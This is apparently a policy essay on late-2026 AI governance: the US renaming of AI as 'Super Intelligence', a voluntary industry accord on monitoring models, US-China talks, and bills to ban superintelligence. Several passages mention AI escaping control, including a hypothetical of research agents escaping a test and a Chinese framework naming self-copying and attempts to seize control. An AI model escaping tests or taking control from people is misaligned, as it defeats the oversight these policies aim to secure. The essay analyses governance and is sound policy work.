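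On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States should replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". A week later, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

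Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text of the order, which defines "super intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including programs that recommend films. The order leaves existing regulations and contracts unchanged, creates no enforceable rights, and places no duty on AI companies.

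MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the White House also applied the term that week to America.gov, a website where people can ask about government services in plain language. Hindustan Times describes the renaming as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. Neither use implies that the government believes machines will soon design their own successors.

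The order may still have legal consequences. It gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition that reflects the capabilities of the new systems. If Congress adopted a narrow definition, covering only AI that exceeds human experts, legislators could impose duties that apply only to such systems. If the definition stayed as wide as the present one, a law on "Super Intelligence" would also regulate spam filters unless it used a second term for the systems that worry people.

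The change has already made some reports harder to follow. In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, writes about "SI leaders" who warn of losing human control. One of them, Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang, was warning about machines far more capable than people. A reader who knows only the official definition could think he meant AI in general.

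### The White House accord and the task force

On the day of the renaming order, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- They will monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models in training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure that models do not break into other systems.
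- An internal team will check that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board will receive the findings and see that the company fixes any problems.

These measures are sensible, and the July attack on Hugging Face is an obvious reason for the promise about breaking into systems. None of the measures limits the automation of AI research. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. A company could therefore keep its word either by letting inspectors work in its offices all year, as in the proposals for embedded auditors, or by commissioning a short annual review.

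The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage in which the signatories accept that it may later make sense to put the steps into law. Until then, a company that breaks its promise mainly risks embarrassment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to act against a false public claim about audits under its existing power over companies that deceive consumers, which is not specific to AI.

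On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that its job is to coordinate federal policy to keep America leading the world in the technology. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the task force has 120 days to examine risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the government. It will also look at how companies report AI-related breaches and hacks, and how the government could better use its existing powers to respond.

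The task force could lead to real duties, for instance if it recommends compulsory incident reports, or it may mostly promote the industry. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high", an argument that believers in the singularity have also made. In *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2025) assumed that the singularity was under way or imminent. He concluded that the United States should keep developing AI quickly, because letting China build superintelligence first would be riskier than building it. He dismissed a pause, but he also wanted lawmakers to protect people from biased AI.

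### A dialogue with two names

American and Chinese officials were discussing AI before the White House adopted the term "super intelligence" for their talks. A few days before Trump met Xi Jinping in September, China Daily covered talks between the two sides under the headline *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the meeting, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

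CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that Trump and Xi agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". But the Chinese government's statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) also attributes the term "super intelligence" to the American side.

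The dispute over the name may be partly about prestige, but it could also affect which incidents the two governments are expected to report to each other. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing testing methods and creating a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents. If a Chinese company's research agents escaped from a test, Beijing should probably send an alert if the channel covers all AI, but officials could honestly decide that the channel does not apply if it covers only machines more capable than people. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi discussed superintelligence at their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, without defining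 it.

The most concrete result of that meeting concerned weapons. Bessent said the leaders agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Without a text, nobody can say which operations count as major, or whether an officer who approves a machine's plan in ten seconds counts as involved.

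Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent speaking of "SI" and Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reporting that Xi wanted to ensure that "AI remains under human control". The two governments could evidently describe a common concern without sharing a term for it. In November 2024, Xi and Biden had already agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement came before the American change of vocabulary, so this kind of cooperation did not require the new term. The term may have helped interest Trump in the subject, but the record can't establish that.

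The two countries are still competing despite the dialogue. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. At a regional summit in the same city, Trump rejected any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. An agreement on pacing would have to bind both countries, and Trump was ruling that out while his officials set up a channel where they might negotiate one.

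### Wang's post and the calls for a ban

On 22 November, Wang published an essay on X that began "Superintelligence is arriving". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes it at length. Wang argued that models are already intelligent enough to far surpass people in every field, but still lack specialist know-how, practical connections to other systems, and experiments. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He also called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely.

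Wang wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path", but did not commit Meta to slowing down. In a follow-up he said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called for all companies, including Meta, to devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving customers instead of recursive self-improvement. This resembles IFP's proposal to move chips to other work, but a promise about shares of computing power is weak when the total is growing. A company with 100 units of computing power might use 20 of them to automate its research. If it grew to 300 units and cut the share to 15%, it would use 45.

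Politicians reacted the same day. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027. Senator Bernie Sanders urged the incoming Democratic majority to do the same and to stop construction of new data centres.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already unveiled a bill to do much of this, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September, two months before Wang's post. The post could therefore have revived the campaign but did not start it. According to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until federal safety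 rules were in place. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

This bill would create by far the heaviest duties of any American proposal that uses the word, but it has not passed. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 if it doesn't pass before then, and the sponsors would have to introduce it again. They would then probably need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The bill is good evidence that prohibition has reached national politics, though it does little to show that prohibition will become law.

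The reaction to Wang also revived the argument about who leads the debate. Common Dreams quotes Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, who agreed with much of the essay but noticed that Wang never said the government should intervene. Fithian wanted public discussion to stop "taking its cues from the AI industry". Events partly support him, since Ansari cited the warnings of company scientists as her reason for acting. But she and Sanders drew a conclusion that Wang had avoided and that would badly hurt his employer. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected the premise. She saw no risk that superintelligence was coming and thought the danger was the people who control the technology.

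### China's rules, and rules for present harms

China's government has talked about AI mainly as something to use. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods and public services. The government wants more than 70% of relevant users to have adopted smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. These targets measure adoption rather than how quickly models improve, which is what someone worried about an intelligence explosion would measure.

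China's rules still bind AI companies more firmly than the White House accord does. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules on content, and those whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules serve censorship as well as safety, and a one-party state can impose them quickly, so the framing alone does not explain the difference from the United States.

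China's 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. This gap is relevant to the singularity framing because a Chinese company could automate its own research without the measures applying. American and European legislators, who had paid more attention to catastrophic risk, began to cover internal use.

The Chinese government mainly pursues adoption, but it also recognizes a few extreme risks, which makes the contrast less sharp. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a voluntary safety framework that mentioned AI copying itself, gathering resources and trying to take control from people, so officials evidently know the idea. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration.

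Legislators have also acted on AI's present harms. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The House of Representatives passed the act 409 to 2, when AI companies were already talking about superintelligence. The vote counts against the claim that such talk stops legislators from dealing with existing harms. But this was an easy case, because victims could describe the injury, the duty was simple, and few people wanted to defend the offenders, so it does not show what happened in harder cases.

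New York City's law on hiring software was harder to apply. Employers who use automated tools to screen candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that students searched for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The law lets employers judge whether it covers their software, so many may have decided that it didn't. The harm was familiar and the legal duty was precise, but that was not enough to produce compliance when nobody outside the company could tell whether the duty applied, a weakness that thresholds for automated research share.

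### Whom governments consulted

The 2016 council gathered views before it set superintelligence aside. The White House helped organise five public workshops and received 161 replies to an open request for comments. Anyone could take part, though most people would not have known about either.

Governments chose the guests at the Bletchley summit. More than 100 civil society groups, unions and experts signed an open letter complaining that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. A campaign group tried to partly make up for this with the People's Panel.

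The EU consulted most widely on self-improvement. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code of practice with comments from about a thousand participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. But the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the largest AI companies met separately with the drafters, while most other participants could only send short comments. The companies needed some special access to explain what they could measure, but they also had the most to gain from lenient wording.

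A much smaller group produced the White House accord. Hindustan Times reports that Trump hosted nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders for lunch on the day he signed the renaming order. The six companies promised to audit themselves, and no customer, worker or victim of an AI system signed the accord.

The Super Intelligence Force has a broader list, at least on paper. It plans to contact consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The announcement did not mention trade unions, although most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. The force's leaders have backgrounds in government and business. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, and Andrew Ferguson heads the FTC. Emil Michael was a senior executive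 at Uber. Scott Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen's investment firm, which helped fund the campaign against strict AI rules.

Kupor's former job does not determine his advice, but the task force's report, due around the start of February 2027, will recommend what the government should do. If the task force publishes whom it met and what they asked for, outsiders can check whether nurses, programmers and power grid operators changed the report.
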